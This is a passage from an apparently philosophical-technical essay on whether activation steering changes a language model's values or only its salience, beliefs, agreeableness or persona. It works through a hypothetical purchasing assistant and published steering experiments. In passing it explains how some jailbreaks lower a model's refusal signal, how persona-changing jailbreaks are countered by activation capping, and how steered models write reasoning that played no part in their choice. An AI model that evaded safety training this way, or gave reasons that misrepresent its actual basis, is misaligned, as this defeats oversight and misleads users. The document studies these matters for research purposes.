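The buyer then gives extra weight to whichever attribute has the highest salience. For the office paper, the average price is $110 and the average emissions are 7 kg. Supplier A's price has a salience of 10/210, or about 0.05, and its emissions have a salience of 3/17, or about 0.18. For Supplier B, salience is about 0.04 for price and 0.27 for emissions. So this kind of buyer would give emissions extra weight without any steering.

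Now a Supplier C offers paper for $500 with emissions of 7 kg. Nobody would buy from C, but it raises the average price to $240. The salience of price rises to about 0.41 for A and 0.33 for B, while the salience of emissions stays the same. Price now stands out more than emissions, which favours A.

If the assistant valued a kilogram of carbon dioxide at a fixed dollar amount, adding C wouldn't change its choice between A and B. Language models may not share the habits that Bordalo and colleagues found in shoppers, so a stable choice wouldn't prove that the assistant has a settled value. But if steering makes the assistant prefer B, and the preference disappears whenever someone adds an expensive, irrelevant supplier, steering more likely changed what is salient to the assistant than what it values.

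### Association and judgement

Association is a link by which activating one idea activates another. The word "salt" makes many people think of pepper, but they haven't concluded anything about pepper. A judgement connects ideas by making a claim. If someone thinks salt is bad for her heart, she could be wrong, and evidence could change her mind.

A common way to distinguish a judgement from an association is by what can change it. A judgement can be changed by reasons, at least in someone who is thinking clearly, while an association can be changed only by retraining. Someone who fell ill after eating oysters may later learn that a virus was to blame and still feel sick at the smell. The new information corrects her belief, but to lose the association she has to smell oysters many times without falling ill, or together with something pleasant.

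Psychologists long treated implicit biases as associations, for instance between a social group and unpleasant words. In 2009, Pablo Briñol, Richard Petty and Michael McCaslin reported that strong arguments for hiring more Black professors reduced implicit bias more than weak arguments did. Both sets of arguments supported the hiring, so both linked the group with something positive. If the bias were only an association, the quality of the arguments shouldn't have mattered. Some philosophers conclude that many implicit biases are closer to beliefs than to associations.

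The environment vector could work entirely by association. It would activate the idea of pollution, which would activate words such as "clean" and "low", and the catalogue uses those words for Supplier B. The model would then write "B" without comparing anything. In that case, the vector would work much like the wedding vector that Turner's team used on GPT-2-XL.

To check for this, an engineer could give the steered assistant a note saying either that an auditor found B's paper cleaner than A's or that an auditor found A's paper cleaner than B's. The two notes contain the same words, so they should set off nearly the same associations, but they give opposite reasons. A model that judges which paper is cleaner should treat them differently. It could do that without caring about emissions any more than before, so this test can rule out a simple association but can't show that steering changed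 a value.

The contrast between reasons and retraining is less sharp for a language model than for a person. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so any effect of the notes comes from the text it has read. But text can influence a model through repetition as well as argument. Twenty past orders in which the office chose A might make the assistant return to A without giving it any reason to prefer A. The notes avoid this problem because they differ only in what they claim.

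### One choice with two explanations

Suppose that the assistant gives each supplier a burden and buys from the one with the lower total:

burden = cost weight × cost + environment weight × salience × kg of carbon dioxide

The environment weight is how much a kilogram matters to the assistant. Salience is how much of that weight counts in the decision. Let the cost weight be 1, the environment weight 2 and the salience 1.

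- Supplier A: 100 + 2 × 1 × 10 = 120
- Supplier B: 120 + 2 × 1 × 4 = 128

The assistant buys from A. Now suppose that steering doubles the environment weight from 2 to 4.

- Supplier A: 100 + 4 × 1 × 10 = 140
- Supplier B: 120 + 4 × 1 × 4 = 136

The assistant buys from B. If steering doubles the salience instead, the sums become 100 + 2 × 2 × 10 and 120 + 2 × 2 × 4, which are again 140 and 136. The burdens are the same, so the choice is too. Economists call this an identification problem. The data fix the product of the two numbers but not either number alone. (The formula also idealises. Watzl thinks that attention ranks things without fixing how much more of it one thing gets than another, in which case "twice as salient" has no exact meaning for people.)

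An engineer could control salience by putting price and emissions in the same table, in the same type and with the same number of words, varying which comes first, and having the assistant restate both before it chooses. If this brings salience back to 1, an assistant with a doubled weight still buys from B, whose total is 136 against 140 for A. An assistant whose weight never changed goes back to A, whose total is 120 against 128 for B.

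Salience can change what people choose. In 2009 the economists Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft reported an experiment in an American supermarket that, like most shops there, added sales tax at the till. They labelled some products with the price including tax, and sales of those products fell by about 8%. Most customers already knew about the tax, so they had been giving it less weight than they did when it was displayed.

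Steering makes the remedy less certain. The vector acts inside the model while it reads the table, so a balanced page doesn't guarantee balanced processing. The preference for B could survive because the vector keeps pushing emissions forward whatever the page looks like. It is more informative to compare several displays. Suppose that emissions have a salience of 0.5 in a footnote, 1 in a balanced table and 2 in a headline, and that 2 is the maximum. B saves 6 kg, so the most that the assistant will pay for B over A is 6 × environment weight × salience:

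| Display | No steering | Steering doubles the weight | Steering raises salience to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footnote | $6 | $12 | $24 |
| Balanced table | $12 | $24 | $24 |
| Headline | $24 | $48 | $24 |

With the balanced table, both kinds of steering lead the assistant to pay the extra $20, but the other displays distinguish them. Steering that changes the weight on emissions has its greatest effect when emissions are in the headline. Steering that raises their salience has its greatest effect when they are in a footnote and none when they are in the headline, where they already stand out as much as they can. The experiment also needs a range of prices, because the rate at which the assistant trades money for lower emissions is much more informative than a single order.

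### Whether behaviour can ever separate them

The table assumes that salience has a maximum. Without one, steering that doubled salience everywhere would produce exactly the same figures as steering that doubled the weight. This suggests a more general argument:

1. The assistant's behaviour depends on the environment weight and on salience only through their product.
2. Many pairs of weight and salience have the same product.
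3. No experiment can change salience in a known way while leaving the weight alone.
4. Behaviour can separate two explanations only if they predict different behaviour in some situation.
5. Therefore behaviour can never show whether steering changed the weight or the salience.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 2 is arithmetic and premise 4 is hard to deny, so whether the argument succeeds depends on premises 1 and 3.

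Premise 1 describes the formula, but real behaviour includes more than the final choice. A salient topic tends to come up even where it is irrelevant. If pollution is always salient to a model, the model might mention it when asked which paper suits a particular printer, whereas a model that gives pollution a high weight needn't, because the answer doesn't affect emissions. This evidence isn't decisive, since people who care deeply about something also tend to bring it up. But if a model talks much more about pollution without becoming willing to give up any more to avoid it, salience is the better explanation.

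The supermarket labels show that Premise 3 is false of shoppers. Where a shop prints a tax changes how prominent the tax is, but not how much an extra dollar of it matters to a customer. Someone could reply that a steering vector is different, because perhaps it multiplies the influence of emissions by the same amount in every situation, and no way of displaying the information can undo this.

I'd be wrong to dismiss the reply, but it proves less than it seems to.

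Suppose a vector multiplied the influence of emissions in every display, at every price and in texts that never mention pollution. The assistant would then give emissions more weight for every purpose that the working definition of a changed value covers, and calling the effect "only salience" would mean little. The two explanations become impossible to separate only when the difference no longer matters to anyone who relies on the assistant. In less extreme cases, they predict different behaviour, and researchers can also look inside the model.

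### When attention is part of wanting

T. M. Scanlon's theory of desire makes salience part of wanting, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as separate. On his "directed-attention" account, someone desires an outcome if the thought of it keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention keeps returning to what seem to be reasons for it. In *Reasons and Passions* (2002), Scanlon says that he and his wife both count the health benefits of exercise as a reason to do it, but she has a strong desire to exercise and he has none. The difference is at least partly that the reason comes to mind insistently for her.

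If this is right, a vector that keeps drawing the assistant's attention to emissions as a reason against Supplier A may have given it a desire for lower emissions. The choice between wanting lower emissions and merely finding emissions salient would then be a false one.

Archer reaches a similar view by starting from salience. We criticise people for what they notice, such as someone on a blind date who is so taken with the other person's looks that he misses their rudeness to the waiter. Archer thinks this criticism makes sense only if finding something salient, in cases like this, involves an evaluation that it matters, and that evaluation grows out of the person's broader outlook on what matters. A fire alarm gets our attention without meeting these conditions, and Archer suggests that it either is salient in a thinner sense or merely stands out. A steering vector that an engineer adds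 looks more like the alarm, unless it works through a concern the model already had.

Scanlon's account has a similar limit, because it requires a person to see something in a favourable light as well as attend to it. Watzl borrows Nicolas Bommarito's case of a teenager who has been reading Nietzsche and thinks a lot about his parents' help, but only as a sign of their weakness. Similarly, pollution could be highly salient to a model without functioning as a reason to buy anything.

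A person may keep thinking of something in a favourable light without desiring it. In *Desires, Motives, and Reasons*, Copp and Sobel (2002) discuss Scanlon's example of a man who keeps reading computer advertisements and seeing the features of the new models as reasons to buy one. They argue that he might still have no desire for a computer, and could describe his state as a compulsive preoccupation that he wishes to be rid of. They think that Scanlon has described only one of the dispositions that make up a desire. They also note that a small child can want its mother to pick it up, and a cat can want things, without having any idea of a reason.

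Sinhababu would instead explain attention as an effect of desire. On his view, hungry people notice food because they want to eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that desire directs attention to many things besides reasons. Its example is a football fan who wants Ohio State to win and notices news of the game and people talking about it, whether or not this helps the team.

The best reply in defense of the distinction may come from Scanlon himself. He separates what seems to someone to be a reason from what she judges to be one. A teacher who hates a pupil's father may keep seeing the father's pleasure as a reason to deny the child a part in the school play, even though she judges that it is no reason at all. Scanlon would say that she has a desire to spite the father, but nobody would infer that she values spiting him. So if Scanlon is right, steering that makes emissions seem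 like an insistent reason can produce a desire, but that doesn't settle whether the assistant has come to value lower emissions.

Scanlon also considers a case close to steering. A neuroscientist stimulates a man's brain so that he briefly hates certain people and sees harm to them as worth promoting. Scanlon thinks this shows nothing important about the man, because anyone would react the same way and the reaction doesn't show what he is like at other times. But if the neuroscientist changes him so that he is angry whenever he sees those people in future, Scanlon thinks he has become a worse person, even if he disapproves of his anger. The content of the attitude matters, not where it came from. By this reasoning, we learn little about the assistant from a vector added for one order, but a vector that the company leaves in place permanently could change the assistant's character.

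### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known steered model shows how hard these distinctions can be to apply. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers had found a feature, using dictionary learning, that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it, and had then turned that feature up. In the research behind the demonstration, the model described itself as the bridge when researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum.

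The public version mentioned the bridge in almost every response. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day.

This model arguably wanted something. It kept bringing up the bridge, usually favourably, and directed its recommendations towards it, which comes close to meeting Scanlon's condition for a desire. On the simplest action-based theory, the model wanted to talk about the bridge, but that theory attributes desires too readily for this to be strong evidence.

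But it is hard to say what the model wanted to happen. A desire has an outcome as its object, such as visiting the bridge, protecting it or having others admire it, and the replies didn't consistently favour any of these. The model's claim to be the bridge is even harder to explain as a desire. People who love a bridge want to see it or look after it, and they don't usually think they are the bridge. But if the idea of the bridge was so active that it appeared in every answer, a question about the model's own appearance would naturally get an answer about the bridge.

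The $10 question barely tested a trade-off, because the user named no other use for the money and the model gave up nothing by recommending the toll. A more informative test would let the model spend the $10 on either a postcard of the bridge or a repair fund that the conversation had earlier identified as the bridge's and now mentioned only by its account number. A model that wanted the bridge to last should choose the fund, while a model that merely had the bridge in mind would be more likely to choose the postcard. The demonstration consisted mostly of open questions, where the model could mention the bridge without giving anything up. The replies are better explained by the model always having the bridge in mind than by its valuing the bridge.

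## Rival explanations: changed beliefs, a changed persona or a push on the output

Steering could also change things other than value and salience. The purchasing assistant might switch to Supplier B because it now believes something false about the suppliers, is more willing to agree with any suggestion, or is playing an environmentalist. The vector might also make the answer "B" more likely without affecting how the model compares the two suppliers. All of these would lead to the same purchase, so telling them apart requires either giving the assistant a different order to place or examining the model's internals.

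### A push on the output

A steering vector can raise the probability of "B" even if the layers between the point where it is added and the output don't use it, as long as it remains in the residual stream to the end of the network and points partly towards that token.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task that can distinguish such a push from a change in the information the model works with. The model reads a starting state and a series of moves, and writes the new state after each move. Each state has one of four positions and a bit that is 0 or 1. The position depends only on which moves have occurred. The bit also depends on their order, much as turning a square card and then flipping it gives a different result from flipping it first. So the model has to keep track of the bit as it goes.

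Researchers fine-tuned Qwen, a mid-sized open model, to write down the value of a bit as successive moves changed it. Just after the model wrote a value, they shifted its activations to encode the opposite one and left the text unchanged. Suppose the text contains 0, the edited activations encode 1, and the next move flips the bit. The model should then write 1 if it works from the text, or 0 if it works from the edited activations.

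The model's answer matched the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another. Control edits, which were in random directions or left the part of the activations that encodes the bit unchanged, produced that answer about 2% of the time.

The edit might still have supplied a ready-made answer. To check, Shih and colleagues kept the edit but changed the next move, and the model's answer tended to change to match. They also copied in an activation from another run in which the model had gone on to write a different bit from the one the current move required. The model still wrote the required bit in 80% of cases under the first set of rules and 90% under the second. A second family of models gave similar results.

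The bit was just as easy to read from the activations of models that hadn't learned to write out the intermediate states, but the same edit left those models' next answers at chance. So finding that a model encodes pollution doesn't show that the model uses that encoding to choose a supplier.

They then ran a weaker version of the same test on the function vector, a common kind of steering vector. To make one, researchers show a model ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and average the outputs of the few attention components that contribute most to the task. They add this average to the model's activations while it reads a prompt in which the same translations are shuffled, so that "dog" goes with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". This makes the model more likely to translate the next word correctly.

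If the vector works by restoring the model's state after correct examples, copying in that state directly should work too. The table compares four interventions on the scrambled prompts by how much each increases the model's preference for the right answer, as a share of the increase from copying in the natural activations at every remaining layer.

| Intervention | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
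|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at every remaining layer | 100% | 100% |
| Natural activation at one layer | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector shrunk to natural size | 1% | 2% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical difference between Qwen's natural activations on the two prompts, and 26 times as large in Llama. So it changed the answer without recreating the state that normally leads to that answer, at least at the layer where the researchers added it.

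Direction mattered in Llama, where equally large vectors in other directions had little effect or reduced the preference for the right answer. In Qwen, a vector for an unrelated task worked slightly better than the right one, at 67%. An engineer who sees an environment vector produce greener orders should therefore check whether an equally large vector about a topic such as sport does the same.

Another experiment added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it a few layers later. This removed the effect that was specific to the task. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction came late in the network, from about layer 22 of 28 in Qwen. The early layers therefore hadn't turned the vector into a separate, lasting state. We would expect this if the vector only pushes on the output, but it would also happen if some late layer uses the vector as a setting, because subtracting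 it early removes it before it reaches that layer.

One test is harder to reconcile with the idea that steering changes a setting the model uses properly. Researchers gave the right answer an arbitrary label and then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the new labels 93% of the time and Llama 70%. The steering vector's effect didn't follow them, and part of it stayed with the same literal label. If the vector represented "the correct answer", its effect should have moved with the answer. Similarly, if a steered assistant keeps choosing supplier "B" after an office relabels its suppliers, its preference is for the letter.

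Shih and colleagues conclude that an edit changes the state a model's computation relies on only if later computation uses the edited value according to its meaning. It isn't enough for the edit to change the answer or for later layers to respond to it in some way.

Their evidence against steering is narrower than their evidence for the edited bit. In each model, they tested one task at one layer, chosen because steering worked well there, and changed the activations only at the last prompt token. The model might hold the relevant state at other tokens, spread it over several, or build it in later layers. Their vectors were also for grammar and translation, not for anything a model could be said to value.

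It is less obvious what it would mean for a model to use a value according to its meaning. The known rule for the bit is that the next move acts on it. For a concern about emissions, the nearest equivalent is a rule for combining a weight with the facts of each order. Suppose steering raises the value the assistant places on avoiding a kilogram of carbon dioxide from $2 to $4. For toner, Supplier A charges $200 and emits 30 kg, while B charges $230 and emits 20 kg. The assistant should now switch to B, because it values the 10 kg saving at $40 and B costs $30 more. For envelopes, B charges $10 more and saves only 2 kg, so the assistant should stay with A. If steering only pushed the output towards the greener option, the assistant would choose B both times.

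The engineer could also copy the activations from the paper order, where the answer was "B", into an order where A is the cleaner supplier and costs slightly more. The assistant should choose A if the copied activations carry a weight on emissions, and B if they carry the answer "B".

This version of the test can't distinguish a higher weight from higher salience. It also assumes that the unsteered assistant already combines prices and emissions by some stable rule. If it doesn't, the steered assistant will fail too, but not because of the vector.

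### A changed belief

A new belief can change what someone does as much as a new desire can. The steered assistant might believe that A's paper causes more pollution than the catalogue lists, or that the office has a green purchasing policy.

The clearest example comes from the maze network whose steering vectors Turner called "motivational". Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this small network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It takes a picture of a maze as input and moves a mouse through it. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

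The team recorded the network's activations with the mouse at its starting point, once with cheese in the maze and once without. They called the difference the "cheese vector" and subtracted it from the network's activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese.

The mouse may have stopped wanting cheese, or, as team member Peli Grietzer suggested, the network may have stopped detecting it. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the blog post that preceded the paper, describes several ways to test Grietzer's explanation. If subtracting the vector hides the cheese at a particular spot, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in nearly the same place. If subtracting it makes the mouse stop wanting cheese, it should affect the mouse wherever the cheese is. The team found that vectors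 transferred only when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

Adding the vector did almost nothing, which also makes sense if the vector affects perception, because the network could already detect the cheese. When the team subtracted the vector, the mouse often moved exactly as it did in the same maze without cheese. In a few mazes it moved differently, so Mini and colleagues call hiding the cheese an important approximation of what the vector does but "not the whole story".

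Eleven channels in the middle of the network track where the cheese is. Setting a single number in one of these channels to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze. When there was no cheese there, the mouse behaved as if it still wanted it but had a false belief about where the cheese was.

Another vector, which attracted the mouse to the top right corner, is harder to classify. The team computed it by comparing each maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into that corner. They suspected that the network represents how high a priority the corner is and that the vector raises it. But the vector may also make the network represent a path that isn't there. That would explain why adding the vector attracted the mouse but subtracting it had no effect, since most mazes had no such path for the subtraction to hide.

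Even this small network shows something like salience as well. It receives the whole maze as input at once, yet it was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the team controlled for path length.

One way to detect a changed belief in a language model is to give the model a different goal. A belief about A's emissions should affect anything the assistant does with that figure, while a concern about emissions should affect only what it tries to achieve. If the office asks for total emissions from last year's orders and the steered assistant overstates A's, the vector has changed a belief, or at least what the assistant reports. If the total is right and the assistant still pays extra for B, a false belief about the figures probably isn't why. The engineer would have to check other beliefs separately, such as one about company policy.

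Experiments on refusal show that different vectors can have similar visible effects. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and earlier research found a "refusal direction" that makes a model refuse harmless requests when researchers add it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a separate direction for harmfulness that has the same effect.

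They compared the model's activations at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, which includes a few markers after the request. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the prompt, the activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request.

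Zhao and colleagues tested each direction by following a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Without steering, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now took the request to be harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

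The refusal result is weaker than it looks, because a refusal could also begin with "No". The harmfulness result is more convincing, because the same steering that makes a model turn down a request made it give the more agreeable-sounding answer here. The steering therefore can't simply be pushing the model to say no.

The signals along the harmfulness and refusal directions can also vary separately without steering. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work by lowering the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also hardly affects the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) aims to make models safer by coupling the two directions, which assumes that they are distinct.

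Neither kind of steering clearly changes how much the model cares about preventing harm. If steering makes a model mistake a cake recipe for something dangerous, the model may refuse out of the same concern about danger it had before. A company that only counted refusals could conclude that steering had made its model more committed to safety, when it had made the model worse at recognising danger.

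Someone could object that "harmful" is partly an evaluative word. If desires are beliefs about reasons, as Gregory thinks, a model that starts to judge a request harmful may have gained a desire to refuse it. But the model can make that judgement without giving more weight to avoiding harm in general. To test whether the weight has changed, researchers would have to describe the same harm to the steered and unsteered models and compare how much helpfulness each gives up to avoid it.

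### A general tendency to agree

An environment vector could also encode approval if the texts about pollution mostly endorse proposals and the other texts are neutral. The assistant may then accept Supplier B because the vector makes it more inclined to accept any proposal.

Lu, Song and Wang's *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to take this seriously. They had a Qwen model support or oppose 175 statements on social issues, such as whether abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. At a layer just past the network's middle, the activations' position along this direction strongly predicted whether the model would support a statement.

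Steering along the same direction also changed how positive the model judged news headlines to be. It changed the model's choice between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". The model gave its answers as different letters or numbers in different tasks, so a push towards one answer token can't be the whole explanation.

The direction also tracked factual judgements. When the model assessed statements such as "a comes before b", its position along this direction correlated almost perfectly (0.995) with its position along a separate direction that the team had derived from true and false statements. They call the common direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it encodes both what the model treats as good and what it treats as true. They found versions of it in eight models. In the smaller ones, it matched the model's own answers more closely than it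 matched the correct answers, so "true" here means what the model accepts.

Steering against the facts also affected the model's written reasoning. When asked whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet and steered towards the wrong answer, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes first. On questions such as whether aliens have visited Earth, steering in either direction made the model gather evidence for that side. A steered purchasing assistant could therefore write a careful case for Supplier B that played no part in its choice.

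If a model uses nearly the same direction for "good" and "true", that is a problem for the view that to want something is to think it good. Finding that a steering vector increases activation along that direction doesn't show that the model now thinks clean air is better. Any direction that seems to encode a model's preferences, including the task-preference direction researchers found in a Google model, could partly encode assent.

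Reversing the question would help show whether steering has only made the assistant more likely to agree. The engineer would ask half the time whether to buy from B and half the time whether to buy from A. An assistant that is only more agreeable should say yes more often to both questions, while one that gives more weight to emissions should say yes more often only when asked about B.

The engineer could also remove the assent component from the vector. If u is the assent direction, scaled to length 1, then

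v' = v − (v·u)u

is the part of the environment vector v that doesn't point along u. Suppose that v is (3, −1, 0) and u is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then v·u is 1.8 − 0.8, or 1, and v' is (2.4, −1.8, 0). If v' no longer has any effect on the order, the effect depended on the assent component.

Even that result would need careful interpretation. If valuing lower emissions partly means seeing them as good, removing a direction that encodes goodness may remove some of that value along with the agreeableness. It would be more informative if the vector still worked after the removal, though later layers might restore some of what the engineer took out.

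### A changed persona

The last rival is that the assistant is now playing someone else. An environmental activist would buy from B, and might also lecture the office about its flights and recommend a vegan caterer. If the steering replaced the helpful assistant with this character, the activist may have the value in question, but it comes with many other traits that the engineer didn't choose. (Whether this counts as one mind changing or another taking over depends on who has the desires.)

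Researchers have found directions, which they call persona vectors, for character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an automated method for finding them. Software starts from a plain-language description of a trait, such as "evil", generates responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and takes the difference in average activations between the two sets. The best-known examples are for evil, flattery of the user and hallucination.

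These vectors can have very broad effects. Beckmann and Butlin report that a model with high activation along the evil vector produces answers that express a wish for "domination" and for dinner with Hitler. They suggest that such a vector works as a gateway to behaviour already in the weights. If so, steering should fail when the engineer adds the vector after the layers that select the behaviour. A push on the output should still work at late layers, so comparing layers could help to tell the two explanations apart.

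Even a vector for a character trait doesn't identify what the character values. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorts the "evil" responses using a psychologist's classification of the roots of evil. Some characters hurt people for pleasure, while others do it as a means to something else. One vector covers both kinds of character, although philosophers would say that the first kind desires harm intrinsically and the second only instrumentally.

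A persona vector can also affect traits it isn't meant to. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, studied a method that adds a vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training doesn't need to build the trait into the weights, and then removes the vector. Using this method against flattery and hallucination also changed how often the models refused requests, by an amount that varied by trait. So if an environment vector changes the model's refusals or politeness as well as its orders, this doesn't prove that the model has adopted a new character. To show that, the changes would have to make sense together, like those we would expect from an activist.

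There is some evidence on whether steering alone can produce a whole character. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in a small Llama model. Another model graded how well the responses showed each behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
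| Misaligned behaviour, such as manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates and vegan advocates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can strengthen dispositions a model already has but is poor at supplying the knowledge that a particular identity needs. For example, a model can act extraverted on any topic, but it needs to know some chemistry to play Marie Curie convincingly. The order of the categories is somewhat uncertain, because social types reached higher peak scores than personality traits in their experiments on steering strength. Public figures came last in both comparisons.

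The high trait scores don't show that steering reaches something like a model's values, because the grades measure how strongly the text expresses a trait, not whether the model would give anything up for it. The steered responses also averaged only 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80 for prompting. A person who has just become an environmentalist can still answer a question about printer ink, so a model that drops the question to talk about its new concern is more like Golden Gate Claude than like someone whose values have changed.

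Steering can still change how a model identifies itself if the prompt supplies a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) had three open models play 275 characters, including consultants and ghosts, and recorded each model's average activations in each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the default assistant's activations. A model's position along the resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how close it is to its usual persona.

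When the researchers told a Qwen model to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed by Alibaba. After they steered it away from the assistant persona, it replied that it was born in São Paulo. Steering further away often gave the models a mystical or theatrical style. The vector made the models more likely to drop their usual identity, but the new identity came mainly from the prompt. This may be why these characters were more complete than the ones Bas and Novak produced by steering alone.

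One of their examples is close to the purchasing assistant. They had a Llama model play a violent eco-extremist and asked it how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. Without steering, it suggested vandalism and cyber attacks. When they steered it towards the assistant persona, it suggested boycotts and reporting the businesses to regulators. Both sets of suggestions were aimed at protecting the environment, so the steering mostly changed which methods the model would suggest.

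The researchers also developed a way to keep a model near its usual persona, called activation capping. If h is the residual stream and u is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, then h·u measures how much like the assistant the model is at that moment. Whenever this falls below a chosen minimum m, capping adds just enough of u to bring it back:

h' = h + max(m − h·u, 0)u

If the minimum is 5, capping adds 2u when the model is at 3 and nothing when it is at 6. Capping at several layers at once reduced harmful responses to persona-changing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering performance on tests of ability.

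An engineer could apply the cap while the environment vector is on. If the assistant goes back to Supplier A, its preference for B probably depended on moving away from its usual persona. If it still pays extra for B, a change of persona isn't needed to explain the choice.

The cap would miss some changes of character. The axis measures distance from the assistant and reflects little of what a character values. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful answers. Some characters are also so close to the assistant that the cap would hardly affect them. A sustainability consultant, for example, is polite, organised and helpful, and would choose B. To detect this, the engineer could ask the steered model about its job and give it tasks unrelated to emissions. If it mentions its years of experience in green procurement, it is playing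 a consultant.

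## Trade-offs between one good and another

When the purchasing assistant buys from Supplier B instead of Supplier A, it pays $20 more and avoids 6 kg of carbon dioxide, or about $3.33 per kilogram. When it buys from A, it declines to pay that much. The switch from A to B could therefore reflect a small change in the most the assistant will pay per kilogram, from $3.30 to $3.40, or a large one, from nothing to $50.

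An engineer can find the figures by raising B's price a dollar at a time until the assistant switches back to A. Suppose the unsteered assistant stops buying from B when B costs $12 more than A, and the steered assistant stops at $24 more. Steering has then raised what it will pay from $2 to $4 per kilogram. This figure is an exchange rate, the amount of one good that a chooser will give up for a unit of another. It measures value better than a count of green orders does, because the count depends on the prices in the catalogue.

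### Why one exchange rate isn't enough

The price per kilogram could double because the assistant cares twice as much about emissions or because it cares half as much about money. An environment vector that also encodes a lack of interest in prices would have the second effect. The engineer can tell these explanations apart by adding a third good, such as getting an order one day sooner, for which the unsteered assistant might pay $5.

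| What the assistant gives up | No steering | Emissions matter twice as much | Money matters half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars to avoid 1 kg | $2 | $4 | $4 |
| Dollars to save 1 day | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Days of delay to avoid 1 kg | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If money matters half as much, the assistant pays more for everything and won't wait any longer for cleaner paper.

The third row is also a test of whether the assistant is consistent. An assistant that will pay up to $4 to avoid a kilogram of emissions and up to $5 to save a day should wait no more than 0.8 days to avoid a kilogram. If it will wait three days, no single set of weights explains its choices. The rate doesn't have to be constant, since someone can reasonably care less about the tenth kilogram than the first. But it shouldn't change because the catalogue lists emissions as 4,000 g instead of 4 kg.

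### Fitting utilities to choices

Language models often answer the same question differently on different runs, so a model may have no sharp switching point. Economists handle this with a formula that includes noise. In one common version, the logit model, the chance that the assistant buys from B is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6w − 20)/s))

Here w is the value of a kilogram to the assistant, in dollars, so it gains 6w − 20 by choosing B. The noise level s determines how often it picks the option it values less.

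| | w | s | Chance of buying from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | $2 | 4 | 12% |
| Steering raises the value of a kilogram | $4 | 4 | 73% |
| Steering only adds noise | $2 | 40 | 45% |

A vector that only made the assistant's choices more random would nearly quadruple its green orders, but it couldn't raise them to 73%, because noise can only move choices towards 50%. Noise would also reduce green orders when B costs only slightly more than A. If the difference were $5, for example, B's share would fall from 85% to 54%.

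Researchers can give each option in a choice a score, called its utility, even when the options have no price or weight, such as writing a poem or solving an equation. Mazeika and colleagues introduced a method for language models in 2025 in which a model chooses between many pairs of options, and software finds the utilities that make those choices most likely. The chance of choosing A over B is Φ(μ_A − μ_B), where μ is an option's utility and Φ converts the difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84%, and 2 gives 98%.

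The fitted utilities have no natural zero or unit, and their scale depends on how noisy the model's choices are. If steering makes the model choose more consistently, the utilities move further apart even if its values haven't changed. A larger gap between a green option and a dirty one is therefore not enough to show that the model's values changed. The green option also has to move relative to the other options.

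### Separating costs from beliefs

A changed belief can also distort the measured exchange rate. Suppose the assistant values a kilogram at $4 but gives B's emissions figure only a 50% chance of being true, and expects no saving if it is false. The 6 kg saving is worth 6 × 0.5 × $4, or $12, to the assistant. If steering raises the probability to 90%, the saving is worth $21.60, and the assistant pays the extra $20. An engineer who ignored the belief would conclude that the value of a kilogram had risen from $2 to $3.60, although it stayed at $4.

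Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, avoid this mistake by asking for beliefs and decisions separately. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients who might have a condition such as heart disease or diabetes. In one prompt, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. If p is the probability, the three options have these expected costs:

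- Diagnose the condition: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- Rule it out: p × cost of a missed case
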